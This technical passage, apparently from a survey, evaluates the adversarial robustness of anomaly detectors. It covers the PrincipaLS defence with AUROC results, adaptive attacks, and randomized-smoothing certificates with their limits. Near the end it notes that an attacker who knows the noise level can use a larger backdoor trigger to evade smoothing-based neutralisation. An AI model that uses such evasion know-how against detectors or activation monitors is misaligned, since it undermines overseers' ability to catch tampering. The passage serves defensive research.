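Lo and colleagues proposed a defence called PrincipaLS, which restricts the latents. At each position in the image, it replaces the latent vector with a multiple of one learned direction, then projects the resulting map onto eight learned patterns. The decoder therefore tends to rebuild any input as a normal image, so anomalies produce a large error. The table gives the AUROC of a plain autoencoder on unaltered and altered images, and that of an autoencoder with PrincipaLS that was also trained on altered images.

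| Normal data | Plain, unaltered | Plain, altered | PrincipaLS, altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.964 | 0.051 | 0.706 |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 0.892 | 0.088 | 0.613 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.550 | 0.034 | 0.246 |
| MVTec-AD industrial products | 0.667 | 0.032 | 0.243 |
| ShanghaiTech video | 0.523 | 0.034 | 0.223 |

Training on altered images without PrincipaLS scored only 0.357 on MNIST, so the narrower latent space accounts for about half of the improvement. This supports the view that a tighter region excludes many inputs built to look normal. But on photographs, industrial products and video, the defended detector still ranked most anomalies as more normal than the normal images. The plain autoencoder was already close to chance on unaltered photographs and video, so the defense had little performance to protect there.

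Lo and colleagues also tried two attacks tailored to PrincipaLS, and neither reduced the AUROC further. This is reassuring, but Tramèr's survey includes defences whose designers also tried adaptive attacks and probably missed stronger ones. All these tests altered pixels and measured the reconstruction error of images, so they don't directly show how well a detector on activations would perform.

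### Certified scores

A certificate avoids the problem of untried attacks by proving a limit on how much any small change can alter the score. The usual method is randomized smoothing, which adds Gaussian noise η with standard deviation σ to the input many times and averages the scores:

*g*(*x*) = E[*s*(*h*(*x* + η))].

If *s* always lies between 0 and 1, a change δ of length *r* can raise or lower the average only within these limits:

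Φ(Φ⁻¹(*g*(*x*)) − *r*/σ) ≤ *g*(*x* + δ) ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(*g*(*x*)) + *r*/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. *Fortifying Time Series* (2026) applies bounds of this kind to anomaly detection in time series. Suppose σ is 0.25 and a received input has a smoothed score of 0.2. No change of length 0.1 or less can have disguised an input that originally scored above 0.33.

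*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) notes that smoothing works for any model because it needs only the average of a bounded function. It would therefore work with every detector discussed here if the designer capped the reconstruction error or negative log density and rescaled it to between 0 and 1.

The guarantee covers only changes that are small compared with the noise it requires. At a threshold of 0.5, an anomaly with a smoothed score of 0.9 stays flagged under any change shorter than 1.28σ. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 numbers, the noise vector is about 55σ long, or 43 times that length. That much noise can also hide the differences the detector relies on. The designer can't add Gaussian noise to text, but could add it to the activations instead. The certificate would then cover only changes to the activation, and changing a single word can move an activation a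 long way.

Certificates tend to understate robustness in practice. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) found that a supervised classifier of network traffic had higher measured robustness than certified accuracy in every test, by up to 30 percentage points. Part of the gap arises because measured robustness counted only inputs that the classifier had labelled correctly before the attack, while certified accuracy counted all inputs.

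Goldwasser and colleagues propose smoothing the network's own output to neutralise a backdoor without having to detect it. This works if the trigger changes the input by much less than σ. An attacker who knows σ can use a larger trigger, and raising σ to cover larger triggers makes the network less accurate. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) describes smoothing as guaranteeing robustness to additive changes to an input. That guarantee doesn't cover an anomaly that differs from every flagged input by more than the certified distance. For E, a certificate computed on activations would guarantee only that the detector also accepts nearby activations.
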